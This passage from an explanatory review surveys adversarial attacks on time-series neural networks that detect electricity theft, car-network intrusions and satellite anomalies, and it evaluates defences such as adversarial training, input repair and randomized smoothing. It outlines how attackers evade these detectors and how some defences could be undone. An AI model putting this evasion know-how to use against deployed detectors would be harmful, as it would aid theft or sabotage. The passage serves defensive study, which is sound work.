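Extra equipment can detect theft without relying on consumption patterns. A meter at the local transformer measures all the electricity that enters a street, and the total should equal the household readings plus losses in the wires. Altering one household's readings cannot change the transformer's measurement. But if one of 30 average households hides 30 kWh a day, the gap is only about 3% of the street's consumption, which could be hard to distinguish from ordinary losses.

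Li and colleagues tested distillation, a defence that changes the network itself. A second network learns from the first network's class probabilities instead of the original labels, which makes its output less sensitive to small changes in the input. The table compares the best evasion rates for an attacker without access to the network, using a one-step attack that follows the gradient's values and not just their signs.

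| Network | Accuracy before distillation | Accuracy after distillation | Evasion after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 86.9% | 83.6% | 0% |
| Convolutional | 93.5% | 95.2% | 9% |
| Recurrent | 97.5% | 97.7% | 44%, at 11 kWh |

Before distillation, the corresponding figure for the recurrent network was 77%, at 8.4 kWh. Distillation helped that network much less against the iterative attack, which still let the thief evade detection about 70% of the time while reporting less than 4 kWh. The feed-forward network also became less useful to the utility, flagging 16% of honest days instead of 10%.

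### Intruders on a car's internal network

A car's electronic control units exchange short messages over a shared network called the CAN (controller area network) bus. CAN has no encryption or authentication, so any device on it can read all the traffic and send messages under another unit's name. In 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed the danger by attacking a Jeep Cherokee remotely.

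Intrusion detectors look for messages that don't fit the normal traffic. Many use a neural network that predicts the next message or reconstructs recent ones, and raise an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold. An intruder can try to alter the malicious messages so that the error stays below the threshold.

In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors on two sets of recordings. ReCAN contains more than two hours of driving in an Alfa Romeo, to which they added simulated intrusions. The Car Hacking dataset contains false engine-speed and gear messages that researchers sent to a real car.

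The attacker could change only the injected messages, not the genuine traffic, and could use only values that the messages could encode. Longari and colleagues considered three levels of attacker knowledge and used DeepFool and two variants of BIM. They measured recall, the share of malicious messages that a detector catches. The table gives the average fall in recall, in percentage points.

| What the attacker has | BIM with shrinking steps | BIM with Euclidean steps | DeepFool |
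|---|---|---|---|
| The model and its training data | 7.8 | 20.1 | 30.9 |
| The training data only | 0.8 | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| Separate recordings of similar traffic | 2.0 | 5.2 | 10.4 |

Access to the model roughly tripled the damage from DeepFool, whereas access to its exact training data made no difference. But Longari and colleagues split each dataset in half to produce the training data and the attacker's separate recordings, so the attacker with separate recordings was not really an outsider. An intruder who had to record a different car of the same model might do worse than the attacker in the last row.

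Individual detectors also varied widely around these averages. DeepFool with full access cut one recurrent detector's recall from 89% to 29% on intrusions that sent random values. CANdito, a larger network that reconstructs 40 messages at a time, never lost more than 12 points on these intrusions.

Some of CANdito's apparent resistance may be due to a weak attack. With full access to CANdito, DeepFool lowered its recall by 9 points, but perturbations computed on three of the other networks lowered it by 11 to 12. The direct attack must have missed these better perturbations. It changed messages by an average of 0.01 of a signal's full range, compared with 0.7 or more for the attacks on the four networks that predict the next message.

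### Evasion that defeats its own purpose

A change of 0.7 of a signal's range is large. It may turn the malicious message into a different one, which matters if the intruder wanted a specific effect. When the intrusion gradually moved one signal to a false value, the algorithm often moved it back to nearly what the genuine control unit would have sent, so the detector raised no alarm but the car received almost normal data.

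Longari and colleagues' attack searches for a small change that avoids detection, but it does not separately measure whether the altered message still does harm. Its evasion rates therefore overstate the danger. Longari and colleagues illustrate this with examples but do not measure by how much. The theft study does not have this problem because its attack optimises the thief's profit directly.

In some tests, the perturbations seemed to make attacks easier to detect. Longari and colleagues suggest that altering a message without knowledge of the detector can make it stand out more. That is plausible for replayed messages, which are identical to genuine traffic until the attacker changes them.

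This explanation is less convincing for intrusions that drive a signal down to zero. With CANdito as the substitute, one attack on these intrusions changed the messages so little that the average change rounds to zero, yet the recall of the four predicting detectors rose by 12 to 17 points. A mismatch between the intrusions used before and after the attack seems a likelier cause. If so, the table understates the losses caused by an attacker who has only the training data.

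The Car Hacking results are erratic in a different way. All six detectors caught every unperturbed malicious message. DeepFool perturbations computed on the simplest network reduced recall on false engine-speed messages to about 15% for five of the six, even when that network was trained on recordings separate from the detectors' training data. On false gear messages, the perturbations did as much damage when the network was trained on the detectors' data, but none when it was trained on separate recordings. Longari and colleagues point out that the signals in this dataset are almost constant, so the detectors may depend on very small differences. A single test on this dataset could mislead about how much an attacker needs to know.

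The intruder also has too little time to compute each perturbation in real time, because messages follow one another so quickly. Longari and colleagues therefore tested whether false sequences prepared in advance would work later, when the preceding traffic looked similar. This worked well for two of the twelve message types, whose signals change slowly. For the other ten, suitable moments were rare. The tests used only recorded traffic, so they could not show how a car would react to the false messages, or how its reaction would change the traffic.

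### Other tests on vehicle networks

Barletta, Caivano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Trustworthy AI for Automotive Security in Multi-Domain Operations*, summarise several earlier tests in which the attacker could not see inside the detector, with widely varying losses. In one study, FGSM perturbations computed on a substitute model reduced accuracy by about 40%. In another, by Barletta and colleagues, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the detector reduced a weighted measure of accuracy by about 70%. Their summary does not make clear whether these are percentage points or relative losses.

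In *Adversarial Attacks on Intrusion Detection Systems in In-Vehicle Networks*, Aloraini, Javed and Rana (2024) gave their attacker a more realistic source of data, the diagnostic port that mechanics use. They trained substitute models on traffic from this port, while the target detectors were trained on a different dataset. According to Barletta and colleagues, the F1 score of a deep neural network detector fell from 95% to 38%, and that of a second detector with a different design fell from 97% to 79%.

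One of the substitutes was also a deep neural network, which may explain why the first detector lost more. Perturbations can evidently transfer between models trained on different recordings, though the loss depends heavily on the target model.

An attacker who relies on queries needs to see the detector's output. In the scenario that Barletta and colleagues describe, the intruder has to break into the detector or into a unit that receives its output. Someone with that much access might be able to suppress the alarms without any perturbation.

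Barletta and colleagues also measured how long a query attack takes against detectors that combine many decision trees. Adding trees slowed the attack for two of the three methods tested, and they suggest using the delay as a deterrent. The deterrent is probably weak, because they estimated the time needed to alter 92,270 messages on an ordinary desktop computer, whereas a real intruder may need only a few messages and could rent faster machines.

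*AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity*, a review of ways to test vehicle security, warns that high accuracy on unmodified traffic does not show that a detector can withstand an adaptive attacker. In Longari and colleagues' Car Hacking results, for example, perfect recall before the attack did not indicate what recall would be after it.

### Anomaly detectors for satellites and servers

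An anomaly detector looks for unusual behaviour without knowing in advance what form it will take. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* tests three such detectors with FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.1 on standardised data. To simulate an attacker without access to the detector, the researchers computed the perturbations on a simpler network of a similar kind. The table gives F1 scores before the attack and under PGD.

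| Detector | Data | No attack | Full access | No access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCRED | artificial series | 0.890 | 0.492 | 0.655 |
| MTAD-GAT | Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| MTAD-GAT | soil-moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| MTAD-GAT | servers | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

The paper's abstract reports that performance dropped "to as low as 0%", but no F1 score in the table is below 0.49. The difference may come from how the researchers calculated the scores. MSCRED's precision and recall under attack were 0.485 and 0.500, the values that result when a detector labels everything normal and the scores are averaged over both classes. In that case, the F1 score for anomalies alone would be zero.

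That interpretation conflicts with the paper's text, which describes MSCRED as labeling everything an anomaly. In that case, its average precision would be close to zero, because only about 1% of the readings are anomalous. Either way, the detector no longer distinguishes normal readings from anomalies, but only the first outcome would help an attacker hide a fault.

The paper also mentions power plants as a target. Its researchers could not obtain the power-plant data that MSCRED's developers had tested it on, so they used the developers' artificial dataset instead. The result is evidence about MSCRED's design, not about a detector in a working power plant.

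The third detector, CLMPPCA, monitored the South Korean satellite KOMPSAT-5. It predicts each sensor's next readings and reports an anomaly when the prediction error is too large. Across the satellite's ten subsystems, PGD multiplied the average error by 5 to 42 with full access to the detector, and by 2 to 26 with perturbations from a substitute model. The error was then always above the threshold, so the detector raised alarms continuously.

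False alarms of this kind are easier to cause than missed faults. Almost any unexpected disturbance increases the model's prediction error, but to hide a fault, an attacker must make abnormal readings predictable. Continuous alarms could help a saboteur if operators stopped trusting the detector or switched it off, but they would not help a thief or a carmaker hiding a defect.

### The emissions scandal

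Ismail Fawaz and colleagues argue that the "dieselgate" scandal made attacks on vehicle sensors a reality, because several carmakers came under suspicion of using special emission controls during laboratory tests. They name no classifier that the cars fooled, and the comparison is only partly valid.

In the best-known case of emissions cheating, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised when a car was undergoing an official test and ran the emission controls fully only then. The laboratory instruments correctly measured exhaust that was cleaner than in ordinary driving. An adversarial perturbation instead changes the recording and leaves the engine as it is. Volkswagen's deception needed only a way to tell a test from ordinary driving, with no neural network or gradient.

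The closest thing to a classifier in the scandal was the software in the car, which sorted driving into "test" and "road". To expose the cheating, an inspector would have needed to make a test look like an ordinary trip to the software or measure the exhaust on the road.

The scandal is better evidence of motive, since it shows that a company can have an incentive to mislead a regulator and control over the equipment under inspection. A carmaker that wanted to hide an engine fault from a network like the one trained on FordA would have a similar advantage, because it could alter the sensor data before anyone else received them. An inspector could avoid relying on those data by using a separate microphone.

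### From experiments to real attacks

The studies of engine noise, vehicle networks and electricity use described here all relied on recorded or simulated data, and none reports an attacker using gradient-based perturbations against a vehicle or grid model in service. The real incidents they mention are of other kinds. Miller and Valasek's attack on the Jeep was a research demonstration that exploited the car's connections and its unprotected internal network. The emissions scandal involved software that changed how the engine ran. Li and colleagues refer to online videos about hacking smart meters, which show that tampering is feasible but do not involve a neural network.

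The test on CLMPPCA came closest to a system in use. The researchers told the detector's developers about its weakness, and the developers reproduced the attack on the version deployed at the Korea Aerospace Research Institute. When the paper appeared, the system was offline while the developers looked for a defence. The testers were authorised and had access to the data and the model, so the test does not show that an outsider could have reached the satellite's telemetry.

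Successful evasion would be hard to document. A theft detector that classifies a day of falsified readings as normal records no theft, and a utility that later finds the tampering may be unable to tell how the thief chose the readings. The lack of reported cases in these studies is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

Attackers may also have little need for gradients. A thief with no model or training data who reported about two thirds of real consumption escaped Li and colleagues' networks in about two thirds of cases. The gradient attack would save the thief much more money, but it requires thousands of labelled days of data and a well-chosen substitute model, and the very low readings it produces are the easiest to catch with a simple rule.

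## How much accuracy retraining on perturbed data restores

The standard defence against these attacks is adversarial training, which means training a network on perturbed series as well as ordinary ones. For each batch of training series, it works as follows:

1. Compute a perturbed copy of every series with FGSM, BIM or PGD.
2. Add the copies to the batch, each with the correct label of its original.
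3. Compute the loss over the whole batch and update the weights to reduce it.
4. Compute the next batch's perturbations on the updated network, because the old ones may no longer mislead it.

Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon} J\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\, Y\big)\right],$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the perturbation and $Y$ for the true label. The attack looks for the highest loss within the budget, and training then lowers that loss.

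The four-measurement classifier from the earlier example had weights of 0.5, −1.0, 0.25 and 0.75 and a score of 0.15, which an attack with ε = 0.1 could lower by 0.25. If adversarial training moved the second and third weights to zero, the score would be 0.5 and the attack could lower it by only 0.125, too little to change the answer. But the classifier would then ignore two measurements that might help with other series, which is one reason adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean data. The thesis *Deep learning for time series classification* describes a remedy from image research that normalises clean and perturbed examples separately inside the network.

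### Retrained classifiers

Rathore and colleagues retrained their 54 ResNets at ε = 0.1, using a version of this procedure that needs less computation. They computed one FGSM perturbation for each training series on the original network and reused it for all 1,500 passes through the data. The table gives accuracy in percent on their five electricity datasets.

| Dataset | Original, no attack | Original, FGSM | Retrained, FGSM | Original, BIM | Retrained, BIM |
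|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElectricDevices | 73.5 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 21.7 | 43.8 |
| SmallKitchenAppliances | 78.9 | 41.6 | 81.1 | 14.4 | 52.0 |
| LargeKitchenAppliances | 90.4 | 69.9 | 86.7 | 60.3 | 84.3 |
| RefrigerationDevices | 51.7 | 4.0 | 52.0 | 1.9 | 49.9 |
| ScreenType | 60.8 | 11.2 | 46.7 | 2.9 | 30.9 |

Over all 54 datasets, the original networks average 80.2% accuracy without an attack and 16.0% under BIM. The retrained networks average 55.6% under BIM, so retraining restored about three fifths of the lost accuracy. The gain varied widely between datasets. On Meat, a set of food spectra, retraining raised accuracy under FGSM from 33.3% to 98.3%, but under BIM only from 0% to 6.7%. Training on a one-step attack can therefore give almost no protection against an attack that takes many small steps, such as BIM.

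Rathore and colleagues do not report how accurate the retrained networks are on clean series, so we don't know how much accuracy retraining removes on them. The loss was probably large on FaceFour, a set of face outlines. The retrained network scored 54.5% under both attacks, whereas the original scored 70.5% under FGSM and 95.5% without an attack.

Yet on 13 datasets, including SmallKitchenAppliances, the retrained network was more accurate on FGSM-perturbed series than the original network was on clean ones. Retraining may have made these networks more accurate in general. Label leaking, described earlier, is also possible, because Rathore and colleagues computed the perturbations from the true labels on a single fixed network.

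Rathore and colleagues state that they used the original network to generate the perturbed series in all relevant experiments. If that includes the test series, the retrained networks were tested only on perturbations computed for the original network's weights. A new attack on the retrained networks would then do more damage than the table shows.

Han retrained InceptionTime on data perturbed with 40-step PGD and tested it on the archive's 128 datasets with six white-box attacks, limited to changes of 0.1. Of the two attacks not yet described, GM makes smooth changes and C&W searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

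| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Han's ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 80.7 | 83.9 |
| FGSM | 48.6 | 57.9 | 62.9 |
| BIM | 45.3 | 57.7 | 54.3 |
| PGD | 43.7 | 53.8 | 55.9 |
| GM | 47.8 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| SWAP | 46.3 | 50.9 | 58.1 |
| C&W | 44.6 | 52.0 | 57.2 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points and restored 10.1 points under PGD, much less than Rathore and colleagues' average gain of about 40 points. It restored as much under BIM but only 4.6 points under SWAP. The attacks still removed 23 to 30 points from the retrained network's accuracy.

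The training perturbations may have been too small. Han's PGD attack moves each measurement by 0.0005 per step, so if training used the same step size, 40 steps could change a measurement by only about 0.02, a fifth of the change allowed in the test. Training on perturbed data took 22 times as long as ordinary training.

Han's own defence, the ensemble in the last column, took about 6.5 times as long as ordinary training. It averages the outputs of six networks, five of which randomly alter each series before classifying it, for example by adding noise, zeroing some points or smoothing the curve.

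Neither study gives separate retraining results for FordA, FordB or ItalyPowerDemand.

### Retrained forecasters

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues (2024) tested two ways to defend an LSTM that forecasts a household's electricity use. They added perturbed copies to the training data and, separately, perturbed the network layer by layer during training. They report that the defences cut the RMSE by 72.41%.

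That figure appears to compare the error under attack before hardening, about 0.29, with the hardened network's error on clean data, 0.080. The hardened network's error on perturbed data was 0.095, which is still about 67% lower than before hardening and close to its error on clean data.

Krishan and colleagues also describe the defence as transferable, because it cut the RMSE by 94.81% on ten years of records used to predict when hard disks will fail. They repeated the procedure on the new data, so the result does not mean that a forecaster hardened on one household would resist attacks in another. The percentage also depends on how much damage the attack did, so a larger reduction does not necessarily mean a stronger defence.

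Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, studied an attacker who withholds a forecasting network's inputs instead of changing them. The network predicts a metropolitan area's hourly electricity demand from the calendar and six weather measurements, such as temperature and humidity. Blocking a measurement is easier than altering it, and missing data look like an ordinary equipment failure. The operator fills each gap with zero or the average value, and the attacker chooses the gaps that change the forecast most.

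Six measurements allow only 64 possible sets of gaps, so the worst one is easy to find, and Xu and Teng found it by exact optimisation. Even when the attacker could block all six, the most damaging choice was usually to block three. Attackers who wanted to lower the forecast had more effect by blocking data than by altering the values.

Xu and Teng defended against the attack by adding two terms to the ordinary training loss, one for the error under the worst upward shift and one for the error under the worst downward shift. Retraining with this loss generally more than halved the shift the attack could cause. Without an attack, the MAPE on test data rose from 6.07% to 6.88% for the network trained on gaps filled with averages, and to 6.95% for the one trained on zeros. An operator using this defence would therefore accept errors about 13% to 14% larger when there is no attack.

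The shift is the distance between the network's forecasts with and without an attack. Since the forecast without an attack became less accurate, the error against actual demand may have fallen by less than half.

### Cleaning the input or choosing a sturdier network

Retraining is impractical for an operator who uses a large pretrained forecaster and cannot change its weights. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, leave the forecaster alone and try to repair the electricity readings before they reach it. When a detector flags a window of readings, their method works in three stages:

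1. Search the same customer's history for the clean window that most resembles the flagged one.
2. Split the flagged window into a slow trend and four bands of faster detail, using a wavelet transform.
3. Shrink the detail bands by the amounts that bring the result closest to the clean window, and pass the result to the forecaster.

They compared this with simpler filters. A Savitzky–Golay filter fits a smooth curve to each short stretch of readings, and a Kalman smoother estimates the underlying level from noisy values. The table gives percentages, and a repair counts as harmful if it raises the forecast error by more than 1%.

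| Repair | Input error removed | Distortion of clean inputs | Harmful repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savitzky–Golay | 31.6 | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| Kalman smoother | 35.8 | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| Wavelets, fixed settings | 42.6 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| Wavelets, settings fitted to each window | 63.4 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| The same, skipping windows without a close match | 61.8 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

Repaired readings can still be far from the true ones. On household data under a query-based attack, the repair reduced the squared error of the readings from 2.52 to 1.64 times the variance of the clean window. Even a flat line at the clean average would do better, with an error of 1. The error of 2.52 before repair implies an attack far larger than the usual ε = 0.1, although windows with almost constant consumption may inflate these averages. The forecasts improved less evenly than the readings, with the repair removing 39% of the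 forecast error caused by the attack on the forecaster TimeLLM but only 9% on TimesFM.

The repair works less well in unusual conditions because the history contains no similar window. For rare events, the method removed 29.4% of the input error and attempted a repair on only 55.1% of the flagged windows. For the rest, it uses a simple forecast that carries recent demand forward. A heatwave, when an operator most needs a good forecast, could be such an event.

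An operator can also pick a network that is harder to attack. *ReLATE+* builds a database of how 14 network designs performed under seven attacks on known datasets. For new data, it finds the most similar known dataset, trains the three designs that did best there and keeps the best of them. Under full attacks at ε = 0.1, the chosen network's attack success rate averaged 1.9 points higher than the best of all 14 designs' and 16.3 points lower than a randomly chosen design's.

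Attacks still succeeded against the chosen network on 42.9% of series in a hand-gesture dataset and 23.6% in a speech-movement dataset. The six datasets cover gestures, other movements and speech, so they give no direct evidence about engines or electricity.

### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence tested only against the attack it was built for may fail once an attacker adapts to it. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues warned in 2019 that attacks designed to evade detectors of perturbed inputs can fool most of them. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites defences that hide a network's gradients, which other researchers later bypassed.

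*Score-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series* (Liu and Luo, 2024) proposes a defence against attackers who query a classifier and use the probabilities it returns. Such an attacker tries to shrink the margin, which is the probability of the current class minus the highest probability of any other class. The defence divides the possible margins into intervals of 0.05 and reverses the order of the values within each. If a change lowers the true margin from 0.34 to 0.32, the reported margin rises from 0.31 to 0.33, and the attacker discards a change that was working.

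On a dataset of leaf outlines at ε = 0.05, the defence stopped up to 91.24% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It stopped very few on two other datasets at ε = 0.15, because more than half of the successful attacks needed at most four queries.

An attacker who knows the rule can undo it. For example, a reported margin of 0.33 lies in the interval from 0.30 to 0.35, so reversing it within that interval gives the true margin of 0.32. Liu and Luo adjust the probabilities only approximately, so the recovered margin would be slightly off. The defence also leaves the predicted label unchanged, so it would not hinder attacks that use only labels, or attacks that transfer perturbations from a substitute model.

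Few time-series studies have tested a defence against an attack designed to defeat it. Xu and Teng's test is the most thorough, because they compute the worst set of gaps for each trained network. Fink and colleagues also repeated their attack on the retrained collimator classifier, which kept some of the accuracy it had gained from retraining.

Han's ensemble is harder to judge. Han argues that random changes to the input make the gradient an attacker computes differ from the one that applies when the ensemble later processes the perturbed input. An attacker can remove much of this difference by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Han's 1,000-step attacks do this to some extent if each step uses a new draw, but an attack designed for the ensemble could do it more fully.

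Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how their defence works but not its exact settings. They tested the defence against two published methods of producing false readings, neither designed to get past the filter. The filter shrinks fast detail and keeps the slow trend, so an attacker could put the change into the trend, perhaps starting with perturbations that carry a penalty on sudden jumps, like those described earlier. *ReLATE+* has a similar weakness, because its attack detector looks for unusual frequencies. Its wavelet test caught about 91% of attacks at ε = 0.1 but 44% at ε = 0.01.

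### Guarantees for every perturbation

Exact optimisation can find the worst perturbation for a small network, whereas an attack may miss it. Xu and Teng's forecaster, like FCN, is linear until one of its hidden units switches on or off. A solver can therefore search the on-off patterns for the highest and lowest forecasts that any weather data within ε of the original values could produce.

Their forecaster has only 70 such units. On a 500-point series, FCN has 256,000, which is probably far too many for an exact search.

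Randomized smoothing works with larger networks. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to a series many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose one of two classes wins a share $p$ of the votes. A bound proved by Cohen and colleagues then guarantees that the answer stays the same for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

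where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and equals about 2.33 at $p = 0.99$. Because one has to estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence and not with certainty.

The limit on Euclidean length makes the guarantee much harder to use for long series. The table shows the noise needed to cover a change of 0.1 at every point if 99% of the votes agree.

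| Dataset | Points | Length to cover | Noise needed (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ItalyPowerDemand | 24 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| FordA | 500 | 2.24 | 0.96 |
| SmallKitchenAppliances | 720 | 2.68 | 1.15 |

A guarantee at the usual perturbation budget looks far more achievable for the electricity-demand data, which gradient attacks damaged least, than for FordA. For FordA, the noise would have to be almost as strong as the engine signal, and the network would still have to give the same answer 99 times out of 100. The demand curve needs noise of only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

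Dong and colleagues found that plain smoothing performs modestly on time series and gives weak guarantees on datasets where networks are easy to fool. They train a single network on noisy series with randomly masked points, then average its outputs over several fixed masks. This makes the votes more consistent, which raises $p$ and extends the guarantee. With convolutional and attention-based networks, the method matched or beat an ensemble of separately trained networks in a fraction of the training time.

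*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) reports that smoothing usually reduced the damage from moderate and large attacks but could make forecasts slightly worse under small ones.

A guarantee also covers only changes that are small under the distance it uses. Shifting a series slightly in time can produce a large Euclidean distance from the original because the peaks no longer line up, even though the two curves look alike. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) therefore develops guarantees for anomaly detectors under dynamic time warping, which allows series to stretch and compress in time. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) adapts smoothing to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of a signal has to move, and how far, to turn it into another.
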